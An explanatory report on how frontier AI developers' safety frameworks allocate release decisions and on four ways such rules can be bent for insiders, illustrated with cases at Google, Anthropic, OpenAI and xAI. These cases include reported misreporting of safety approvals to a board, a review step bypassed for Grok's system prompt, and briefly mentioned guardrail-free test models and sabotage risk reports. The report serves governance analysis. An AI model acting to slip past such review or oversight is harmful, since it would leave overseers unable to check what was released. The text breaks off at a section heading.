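# Keeping AI developers' internal safety rules from being bent to favour insiders

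## Internal safety rules and who decides under them

Companies that build the most capable AI models write most of their own safety rules. They choose which tests a model has to pass before release, who may use it before then, how to guard the files that make it run, and what customers may do with it. California and the European Union now put some of this into law, but the companies still write the details, and their own people apply them. Rules like these can fail when somebody with a connection to the people in charge gets easier treatment than the rules allow. Whether that can happen, and whether anyone would notice, depends first on what the rules are and who decides under them.

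The central document is usually a *safety framework*, a published document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions at a developer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Frameworks cover only the worst outcomes, leaving lesser harms to other internal policies. OpenAI's framework, for example, applies only to "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

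### What the rules look like

The best-known rules tie a capability to a safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of concern (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires strong security, plus safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets the model. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, and OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

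Rules on pre-release review specify who must approve a launch. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds is released to outside users "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

Security rules protect unreleased models, especially their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Someone who copies the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. For unreleased weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, lists encryption, monitoring and access controls such as "multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging". Multi-party approval means that no one person can authorise access alone.

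Finally, usage policies govern what people do with a model. OpenAI, for instance, bars the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) explained that the platform safety teams that define its usage policies also watch for breaches and enforce the policies.

Most usage policies are written for customers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that once AI can automate AI research, a developer will probably also need an internal usage policy, with controls strong enough to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round it. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

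### From finished training to release

Under Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a newly trained model goes through several stages before release, and someone uses judgement at each one.

The first judgement is whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. An incremental update or a smaller version of an older model is covered only if its capabilities have jumped unexpectedly, and a new feature only if it makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

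Every covered model then goes through automated evaluations, and OpenAI fixes in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold is near. Staff still choose how hard to push the model in testing and which observations to include in the Capabilities Report they send to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation with outside experts. It considers the scores but is not bound by them, and OpenAI calls its finding a "holistic judgment".

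OpenAI first announced that Astra, a model from 2026, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. Critical means, roughly, that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The conclusion in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, begins with the words "We now believe", because no single test score measures that ability and people had to weigh the evidence and decide.

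By this time the company may already be using the model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. It describes sandboxes that contain the model during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use it. Under Version 2, a model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", and someone has to decide what counts as large-scale.

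For a model over a threshold, staff then write a Safeguards Report. They choose the safeguards, how to measure each one, and what result counts as a pass. The framework has an appendix of examples, which OpenAI warns against reading as a checklist. The Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this. The group may also consider what other developers have already released. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

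This process ends in a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can then review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary", but Version 2 contains no test for when reversal is necessary.

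Even then, OpenAI decides whether a launch warrants third-party testing and how much of the published results to redact.

### Who recommends, who decides, who can overrule

The table lists these rights at three developers. It leaves out Meta and xAI, so the conclusions drawn from it do not apply to them.

| Developer and version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who changes the rules |
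| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Version 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group, whose members and chair the leadership appoints | CEO, or a person the CEO designates | The board, which may reverse a decision | Safety Advisory Group recommends; CEO or designee decides |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report; colleagues comment on it | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer together | No express power of reversal. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case rests heavily on risks that other developers already pose | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves in consultation with the Trust |
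| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No named body; legal, compliance and safety reviews take place | "The appropriate governance function", unnamed | No named body; there are "escalation procedures" | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and makes the judgement calls on what it means. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board.

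These texts change often. Anthropic's is the fifth since late February 2026. OpenAI's is the least settled of the three. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after Astra neared the Critical threshold. OpenAI had written in Version 2 that it expected an update before any model reached that threshold. A new version could change who holds the decision rights in the first row. OpenAI has also brought in outsiders since October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Evaluating a model is not the same as deciding whether to release it, though better evidence could make a bad decision harder to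 defend.

Management decides on the safety case for its own product. A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptably low. At OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive decides alone or with others, and at Google DeepMind a function inside the company decides. Managers have this role because they know the model, they can act within hours, and someone has to be accountable for the result. But the same managers are also responsible for revenue and launch dates, and the frameworks give them wide discretion.

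The checks on them vary in strength. Of the three policies, only OpenAI's explicitly gives the board power to reverse a release decision. To use that power, the board needs to know what happened, and under Version 2 the committee gets "visibility into processes" and information from the leadership whose decision is in question. Anthropic requires two people to agree, which should make a quiet favour harder, but its policy has no provision for a disagreement between them. Its board and the Trust receive each Risk Report and the internal feedback promptly after approval, so they at least learn of objections.

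Google DeepMind's text is the hardest to hold anyone to, because it names nobody. A newsletter commentary on the April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Judging by the text, these criticisms seem fair. The company may well have precise internal procedures, but outsiders cannot check its decisions against them.

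### Insiders, exceptions and overrides

In this report, an *insider* is anyone with a tie to those who decide under a rule. This includes the executives themselves and their teams, relatives, friends, investors and favoured partners. Security engineers use the word more narrowly, for an employee or contractor who might steal or misuse a model. Google DeepMind uses "insider misuse" in this narrower sense. It judges that background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with such misuse, and therefore requires its review of misuse safeguards before external deployment but not before internal use. Most controls of this kind would miss an investor who is not on staff.

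*Insider favouritism* means applying or shaping a rule more leniently because of who benefits, and not for a reason the rule recognises. A friend of the chief executive who gets early access to a model has received no favour if a stranger with the same qualifications would have got it too. A company that loosens a rule for everybody because its competitors have done so is responding to *outside pressure*, which comes from rivals, governments, customers or markets and bears on the company as a whole. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's early pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's later retreat from that pledge was, at least on its face, a response to outside pressure.

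An *exception*, or waiver, is permission not to follow a rule in one case. Google DeepMind's framework includes one in a footnote. The company normally assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment, but it may skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to "a small number of trusted testers", if the appropriate governance function accepts the risk. The exception is sensible because a handful of vetted testers can do less damage than the public. But it could easily be used to favour a partner, because the framework doesn't define "trusted" or name the body that grants the exception.

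An *amendment* changes the text of the rule. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see its Risk Reports in full, and instead set a minimum of 200 employees. It explained in a public changelog that it needed to compartmentalise highly sensitive information as the company grew. Readers can therefore see the change and disagree with it, whereas an exception leaves no trace unless somebody records it.

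The power to amend a safety rule matters as much as the power to make decisions under it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and the chief executive or a designee decides on them, as with releases. The person the rule is meant to constrain can therefore rewrite it, subject to the board. The procedure for the companion *Frontier Governance Framework* is somewhat tighter. OpenAI commits to present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee, and to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

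The last term is *executive override*, which means a senior manager setting aside a control that binds everyone else. Releasing a covered model without the automated evaluations would be an override, and so would taking a copy of unreleased weights without the second approval. But the term is easy to apply too widely. A chief executive of OpenAI who rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice is not overriding a control, because Version 2 gives the chief executive that decision. The more discretion a framework gives a company's top executives, the less they need to break it, and the less outsiders can learn from a clean record of compliance.

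### Why some discretion has to stay

A developer could remove this discretion by letting test scores decide. Anthropic's first policy, of 2023, came closer to that than its later one, because it relied on evaluations specified in advance. In 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger level, explaining that its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, having found that the shorter one pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. Developers have an interest in looser rules, so explanations like these deserve some suspicion, but the problem is real because a test designed for last year's models can miss what this year's models can do.

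Some exceptions are justified for the same reason. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen gets a low score on a capability test whether or not it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore tests for dangerous capabilities with a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean building a separate variant. Testers need permission to use this *guardrail-free model*, which lacks the training or filters that would make it refuse harmful requests.

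Letting testers use a model with relaxed safeguards serves the purpose of the rule that requires safeguards, since nobody can choose the right ones without knowing what the model can do. The permission would be equally justified for a different tester. It can also carry conditions. When Anthropic relaxed its safeguards for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users in 2024, it required access controls and monitoring in their place. Giving the same model to an executive who finds the refusals tiresome, or to an investor who wants to see what it can do, involves the same technical step but doesn't help anyone choose safeguards.

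## Four ways a rule is bent for insiders, with cases from AI companies

Insiders can get easier treatment than a safety rule allows in four ways. A manager can grant them an exception, or the company can change the rule. Someone can interpret the rule so narrowly that it no longer covers the case, or ignore it, sometimes while telling the board that everyone has followed it.

Seven incidents at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI illustrate these routes, though several remain allegations. Each incident's grade depends on who gained and why. Evidence of insider favouritism is *clear* if a person or partner with a tie to the decision-makers got something that a stranger would not have got, and the record shows that the tie was the reason. None of the seven incidents meets this standard. Evidence is *arguable* if such a person or partner gained, or stood to gain, but the reason is unknown or in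 dispute. It is *weak* if the company as a whole gained, or if nobody can say who gained. A weak grade does not mean that the company behaved well, since it may have broken a rule badly for reasons unrelated to favouritism.

### Granting an exception

An exception starts when a team or a partner cannot meet a requirement, at all or in time, and asks for permission to go ahead anyway. The person who administers the rule, or their boss, decides. A company that keeps good records will record the request, the decision, the reason and any conditions. If the boss agrees informally in conversation, the only evidence later is a product that was released without meeting the requirement.

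Favouritism usually shows in a pattern of exceptions. The same people keep getting permission while others with the same problem do not, or the usual conditions are missing when the request comes from somebody important. A single exception reveals little on its own, though it helps to compare what the reviewers wrote with what the deciders read.

That comparison is at the centre of a dispute over Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a syndicated Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. Google's leaders had declared a "code red" by December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and accepted more risk to catch up. Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in products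 labelled "experiment". After staff tested Bard, one employee reported that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba advice would probably end in serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message in an internal group asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

Jen Gennai ran Google's responsible innovation group, whose job was to uphold the company's AI principles. In March, members of her team submitted a risk evaluation which concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) relayed a more serious account from the New York Times, whose sources alleged that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai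 altered the document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks.

Gennai gave Business Insider a different account, saying that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to a committee of senior leaders from product, research and business. She said the committee then decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She also told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. A Google representative said that users and commentators had recognised the "significant caution and limits" of the release.

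Both accounts could be partly true. Gennai could have added risks to the list and also removed the recommendation. If making a recommendation was outside the reviewers' role, removing it was a correction. But the senior leaders may then have decided without knowing that the two people who had examined Bard wanted to stop it, which was probably the most useful information in the document. The document's version history would show what changed and when.

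The leaders in effect granted a conditional exception. This is weak evidence of insider favouritism, because Google as a whole gained by getting a product out in a race against OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither report contains an allegation that Gennai, a friend of hers or a favoured partner got anything from the launch, and outside pressure is enough to explain the exception.

Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary at the time, except for research papers, Google Cloud deals and a few sensitive topics. Google DeepMind's later *Frontier Safety Framework* is firmer than a voluntary review, but a chatbot that gives bad scuba advice is not dangerous enough to fall under it. Since the framework doesn't say who makes the decisions, outsiders would find a dispute like the one over Gennai's edits no easier to settle today.

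### Amending the text

An amendment often comes from an executive bound by the rule. Of the four routes, amendment leaves the best record, provided the company publishes the old and new versions. The main warning sign is timing. A company that loosens a requirement shortly before having to meet it gives people reason to suspect that it was going to fall short, especially if it doesn't give a real reason for the change.

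Unwritten amendments are harder to catch. Google scored its products on several criteria to judge whether they were ready for release. At a meeting in December 2022, Gennai suggested that engineers still had to reach 100 per cent for child safety, but that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Anyone who then applied the lower figure was applying a new rule, and the public knows of it only because the discussion reached Bloomberg.

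Anthropic amends its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in writing, and the change whose timing drew the most suspicion came in May 2025. The policy then sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The baseline, ASL-2, called for defences against opportunistic attempts to steal a model's weights, while ASL-3 called for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic explained when it first applied ASL-3 that a model needs this level if it has reached a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one.

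The earlier text of ASL-3 explicitly excluded theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" in its public list of changes. About a week later, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4.

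There is a reasonable case for the new wording. An expert employee with legitimate access is about the hardest thief to stop, ASL-3 was never meant to be the highest level of security, and the policy still required controls against basic insider risk. But the exclusion depended on whether an employee had access to systems that process model weights, and outsiders do not know how many employees do. If it is a large share of the technical staff, the change was not minor. Readers have also disagreed about whether "insiders" means only Anthropic's employees and contractors, or also staff at the cloud companies whose machines hold the weights. The standard protects against much less if the term includes cloud staff.

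The amendment's timing is more troubling than its wording. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but under its policy that uncertainty was enough to require it. It is unknown whether the company could have met the earlier text on launch day. If it could, it had no need to rush the amendment, but if it could not, the amendment let it avoid choosing between delaying the model and admitting a breach.

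The insiders in this footnote are employees who might steal model weights, and nobody has alleged that the amendment gave a friend, investor or executive easier treatment. Staff with access to the weights may have escaped some intrusive controls, but that is a minor favour. The company as a whole gained a standard that was easier to meet in time for a launch. The evidence of favouritism is weak, though the case shows why amendment dates matter.

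Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In its account of version 3, it said that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible and that it had been improving the safeguards since May 2025. Outsiders could object to the footnote within days because Anthropic kept a public changelog, and no other company in these cases published as much that critics could use.

### Reading the text narrowly

A rule can be bent by reading it narrowly. A lawyer or policy officer, or an executive who cites one, decides that the rule does not cover the case at hand, without needing permission or changing the text. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves room for this because it does not define "large-scale internal deployment".

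At best, such a reading is recorded in a legal memo or an email. Often the only evidence is a remark that two people remember differently. The reading would not appear in a record of exceptions, since nobody asked for an exception. It looks suspicious if it first appears just before a launch and nobody applies it to the next model, and more suspicious if the person it is attributed to does not recognise it.

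A company does not have to choose the convenient reading of an unclear rule. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached one of the policy's thresholds, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying on those assessments alone, it had committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports cover the danger that a model might work against the people using it. Anthropic published a version of the report for Claude Opus 4.6.

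Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described something close to the opposite at that company. A federal court in California heard her videotaped testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). That board reviewed new models before release (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "No".

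Murati did not rely on Altman's word at the time. She went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, Peters wrote, she made sure that the model went through the board. By her account, then, the rule held because she was senior enough to check the claim with the company's top lawyer. An engineer a few levels down might have taken the chief executive's word for it.

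There are good reasons to take Murati's account seriously. She was under oath, she was describing a conversation she took part in, and a witness could contradict her about the check with Kwon. But she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab. She also spoke of "misalignment" between the two men's accounts, which leaves some room for a misunderstanding. A chief executive in a hurry could mistake a lawyer's view that a model probably falls outside a rule for a definite answer.

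*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that, by some accounts, Murati fed complaints about Altman to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, who took them to the board before it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Days after the dismissal, she was the first to sign the staff letter threatening a mass departure. Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow". This counts against Murati as a guide to the dismissal, but it has less bearing on what Kwon told her about one model. It also makes a simple grudge less likely, as does her testimony that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

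Altman defended his honesty in general terms when he testified the following week. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he first replied "I believe so" and then changed his answer to a plain yes, Quartz (2026) reported. The lawyer also put to him that Murati and other former colleagues had called him untruthful. Altman's lawyers later filed a brief objecting to how Musk's side had conducted the questioning, Tech Brew reported. None of these replies addresses what OpenAI's lawyers did or did not say about the model.

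The trial produced no finding for or against Murati's sworn testimony either. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The timing of the suit had nothing to do with the safety board.

This case arguably shows insider favouritism. If Murati is right, the chief executive said his own launch was exempt when nobody had exempted it, while other staff would have had to go through the board. But a faster launch would also have served the whole company, and nothing in her testimony suggests that he benefited privately.

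### Skipping the rule or misreporting its status

Anyone who can act before a reviewer notices can skip a rule, even without authority. An engineer can do it with the right access, and a partner can do it by starting before asking for approval. Misreporting a rule's status, by contrast, takes someone others rely on for information, who at a board meeting is usually the chief executive.

Nobody writes a memo recording the breach, so it comes to light when somebody compares two facts that conflict or asks a second person. For example, a launch may have no approval on file, or a statement to the board may contradict the safety committee's decisions.

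OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this committee had cleared three new GPT-4 features, which were "somewhat controversial". Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that only one had been approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from an excerpt of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Hagey drew on insiders' accounts, so the episode is reported rather than established.

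The same excerpt says that Microsoft ran a test in India without the joint committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell the board. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave more detail in a passage of their April 2026 New Yorker article, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Tasha McCauley, another director, was leaving a meeting when an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the board and had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". Hagey wrote that Microsoft tested GPT-4, but Farrow and Marantz wrote that it released an early version of ChatGPT before completing a required safety review.

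In both cases, and in Murati's, the truth came out because someone spoke to a second source, and McCauley apparently found out about India by luck. As directors, Toner and McCauley could dismiss the chief executive, yet they depended on him to tell them what the safety committee had done.

Toner has said that this was normal. In a 2024 podcast interview, covered by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Hetzner noted that Toner's remarks, taken alone, could look like resentment, since she had lost a boardroom fight with Altman. Shivon Zilis, another former director, gave some support to the ChatGPT claim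 when she testified in 2026 that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication to it. Zilis has close ties to Musk, who was suing, so her testimony is weaker support than a neutral witness's would be.

In the case of the GPT-4 features, the company gained if it released them sooner, and Altman got an easier meeting with his board. As chief executive, Altman is an insider, so this is arguably a case of bending a rule for an insider, but only just. In an article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", which criticises the company's incentives more than favouritism.

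The India test is also arguable, but it is better evidence. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and a key investor, tested an unreleased model without the approval that the rule required. A customer with no stake in OpenAI is unlikely to have had that chance, and might have faced consequences for taking it. But Microsoft seems to have gone ahead on its own, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI agreed beforehand, so any favour lay in the silence afterwards.

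The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days, with a largely new board. Altman told the court in 2026 that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the directors had given him little justification for it.

A law firm then reviewed the affair, but the company never released a written report. Farrow and Marantz found current and former employees who were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Altman told them he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the reporters that doubts about the review might require another investigation. In the summary by thezvi, a hostile critic, the review covered only possible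 crimes and was "mostly fake", though he also thought their article went out of its way to make things look suspicious. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the internal memos against Altman contained no smoking gun. Still, a published report could have established what the joint committee approved and who knew about India, which are fairly simple questions of fact. Years later, the public still has to rely on leaks and podcasts to answer them.

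In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would leave its Safety and Security Committee, which would become an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which until then could only make recommendations, gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Kolter described this power slightly more modestly the following year, saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

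Taking the chief executive off the committee that checks him was an obvious improvement, but it does not fix the weakness in these three cases. The old board had plenty of power but lacked information that did not come through Altman, and the committee still relies heavily on what the company's leadership tells it. An outsider cannot tell whether a false report of an approval would reach the committee today, or whether anyone would correct it.

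xAI, Musk's AI company, acknowledged that someone had broken its rules by making an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions Grok receives before a user's question. On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic and broke xAI's internal policies, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. An employee made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and it somehow bypassed the normal code review, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. xAI did not say what happened to the people responsible.

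Users noticed within hours because Grok's answers were so odd. An instruction that slanted replies only when somebody asked about the topic could have lasted much longer.

xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February 2025, The Decoder (2025) pointed out. Press accounts at the time described the February change as an instruction that shielded Musk himself from criticism. If that is right, it is the only one of the seven cases in which the direct beneficiary was the person who runs the company. It would also be the nearest of them to clear evidence. It stays at arguable because xAI called the change unauthorised, and no public evidence shows that Musk asked for it or that a manager waved it through. An employee who wanted to please the boss could have done it unprompted.

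The May change is weak evidence that a rule was bent for insiders, since nobody has shown that any particular person gained from it, and it embarrassed the company. But it does show that, whatever xAI did after February, within three months someone, possibly the same person, could again rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without a reviewer stopping it.

After the May incident, xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Publishing them is a good remedy for this trick, because anyone can look for an instruction that protects Musk or pushes a political claim. But it works only if the published prompt is the one Grok uses, and staff can also change a model's behaviour in other ways.

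Staff are also most likely to notice a change that the public cannot see. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California court, claiming that it had fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in Grok, as Law360 reported in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If the court upholds his claim, other xAI staff who spot an unauthorised change will have had a reason to keep quiet about it.

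## Telling insider favouritism from outside pressure

When an AI company bends a safety rule, the usual explanations are that someone close to the decision-makers wanted something or that the company as a whole felt under too much outside pressure to keep the rule. Outside pressure was enough to explain Google's launch of Bard, while Microsoft's unapproved test in India looked more like a favour to a partner. The difference matters because a remedy that works well against favouritism can do almost nothing about pressure.

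### The same approval for two different reasons

The model below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Someone asks to go ahead with something that a safety rule forbids. The decider approves if

B − R + w·b > 0

B is the company's gain from going ahead and R is the risk, both as the decider sees them. The insider's private gain is b, and w is the weight the decider gives it. The weight is 0 if the decider doesn't care about the insider, and 1 if the decider values the insider's gain as highly as the company's.

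Suppose a request would gain the company 2 and carries a risk of 5. A decider who gives no weight to an insider's gain (w = 0) gets 2 − 5 = −3 and refuses. If an insider stands to gain 8 and the decider gives that gain half weight (w = 0.5), the sum becomes 2 − 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 1, and the request passes because of favouritism.

Outside pressure can also lead the decider with a w of 0 to approve the request. If a rival launches a competing product and waiting would lose the company customers, B rises from 2 to 6. The sum is then 6 − 5 = 1, so the request passes.

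Since the total is 1 either way, someone who learns only that the company approved the request cannot tell whether the cause was favouritism or outside pressure. They would need to know what a different decider would have done, or what would have happened without the rival's launch. If the cause was favouritism, a decider with no tie to the insider would have refused, and the request would have been approved even without the launch. If the cause was outside pressure, a decider with no tie to the insider would also have approved, but without the launch the request would have been refused.

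Pressure can also lower R. If a rival has already released a similar model, a decider may argue that most of the danger exists anyway and count only what the company would add. If the decider counts 1 instead of 5, the result is 2 − 1 = 1, and the request passes although B hasn't changed. Anthropic calls this *marginal risk analysis*, and both its framework and OpenAI's allow it.

Favouritism is rarely the conscious calculation that the model describes. A decider who wants to help a friend is more likely to lower the risk estimate from 5 to 1, perhaps sincerely, than to openly add four points for the friendship. With the lower estimate, the file will look just like that of a company that applied marginal risk analysis in good faith.

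### Why deciders favour people they know

The w·b term has a close relative in the economics of organisations. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, studied supervisors who rate their subordinates at firms with no objective measure of performance. In their model a supervisor cares about his own pay and also, to some degree, about the subordinate's. The degree can be negative if he dislikes the person. The firm compares his rating with its own information and cuts his pay by an amount that grows with the square of the gap. The supervisor's best response is to distort the rating by

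liking × stake ÷ price of favouritism

Doubling the effect of a rating on the subordinate's pay doubles the distortion in the rating, and doubling the firm's penalty for a discrepancy halves it. The distortion doesn't require a bribe, only that supervisors like some people more than others.

Safety decisions at AI companies are much like these ratings: they rest on judgement, and the people waiting for an answer may have a great deal to gain from it. If the model applies here, distortion should be worst for the most valuable launches. People who distort a decision also probably risk little, because a company seldom has a second, independent estimate of the risk to check the first against. Outside evaluators with good access could supply that second estimate.

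Prendergast and Topel found that firms may respond with bureaucratic rules that give extra weight to things a supervisor cannot distort, such as seniority, even though this wastes some of what the supervisor knows. Fixed test scores would play a similar role in a safety framework, with a similar drawback.

Their other main result is that a firm can sometimes do better by tolerating favouritism than by eliminating it, because bosses enjoy having power over people's pay. I don't expect this to carry over to safety rules, because the workers in their economic model get higher pay to make up for the arbitrary treatment, while members of the public who bear the risk of a dangerous AI model get no compensation.

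Favouritism also depends on what the insider can give back. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a principal who relies on a supervisor for information about an agent. At an AI company, the principal could be the board, the supervisor the chief executive, and the agent a team that wants to launch. If the supervisor and the agent can trade favours that the principal cannot see, the supervisor may hide what he knows. In Tirole's simplest example, this makes the supervisor so unreliable that the principal would do better not to hire him.

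These favours are rarely money, which would be too easy to trace. Tirole's examples include workers who keep the peace for a foreman who covers for them, and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. The contractor can always say it hired the official for their talent, so the principal may see the favour but be unable to prove that it was one. A board that found an investor using an unreleased model would have the same problem, because the investor might also be a good tester.

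Long relationships make such deals easier to keep because each side can repay the other later. Tirole therefore saw a case for moving supervisors around, hiring outsiders and relying on impersonal rules. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996), however, argues that under some conditions giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion between them and their workers.

A supervisor can also help an insider by not looking. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguished an agreement to misreport what supervision found from an agreement to stop supervising in exchange for a favour. The second may be more dangerous in safety work, because if a reviewer never orders a test, there isn't even a buried result for somebody to find.

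### Why a sincere promise becomes costly to keep

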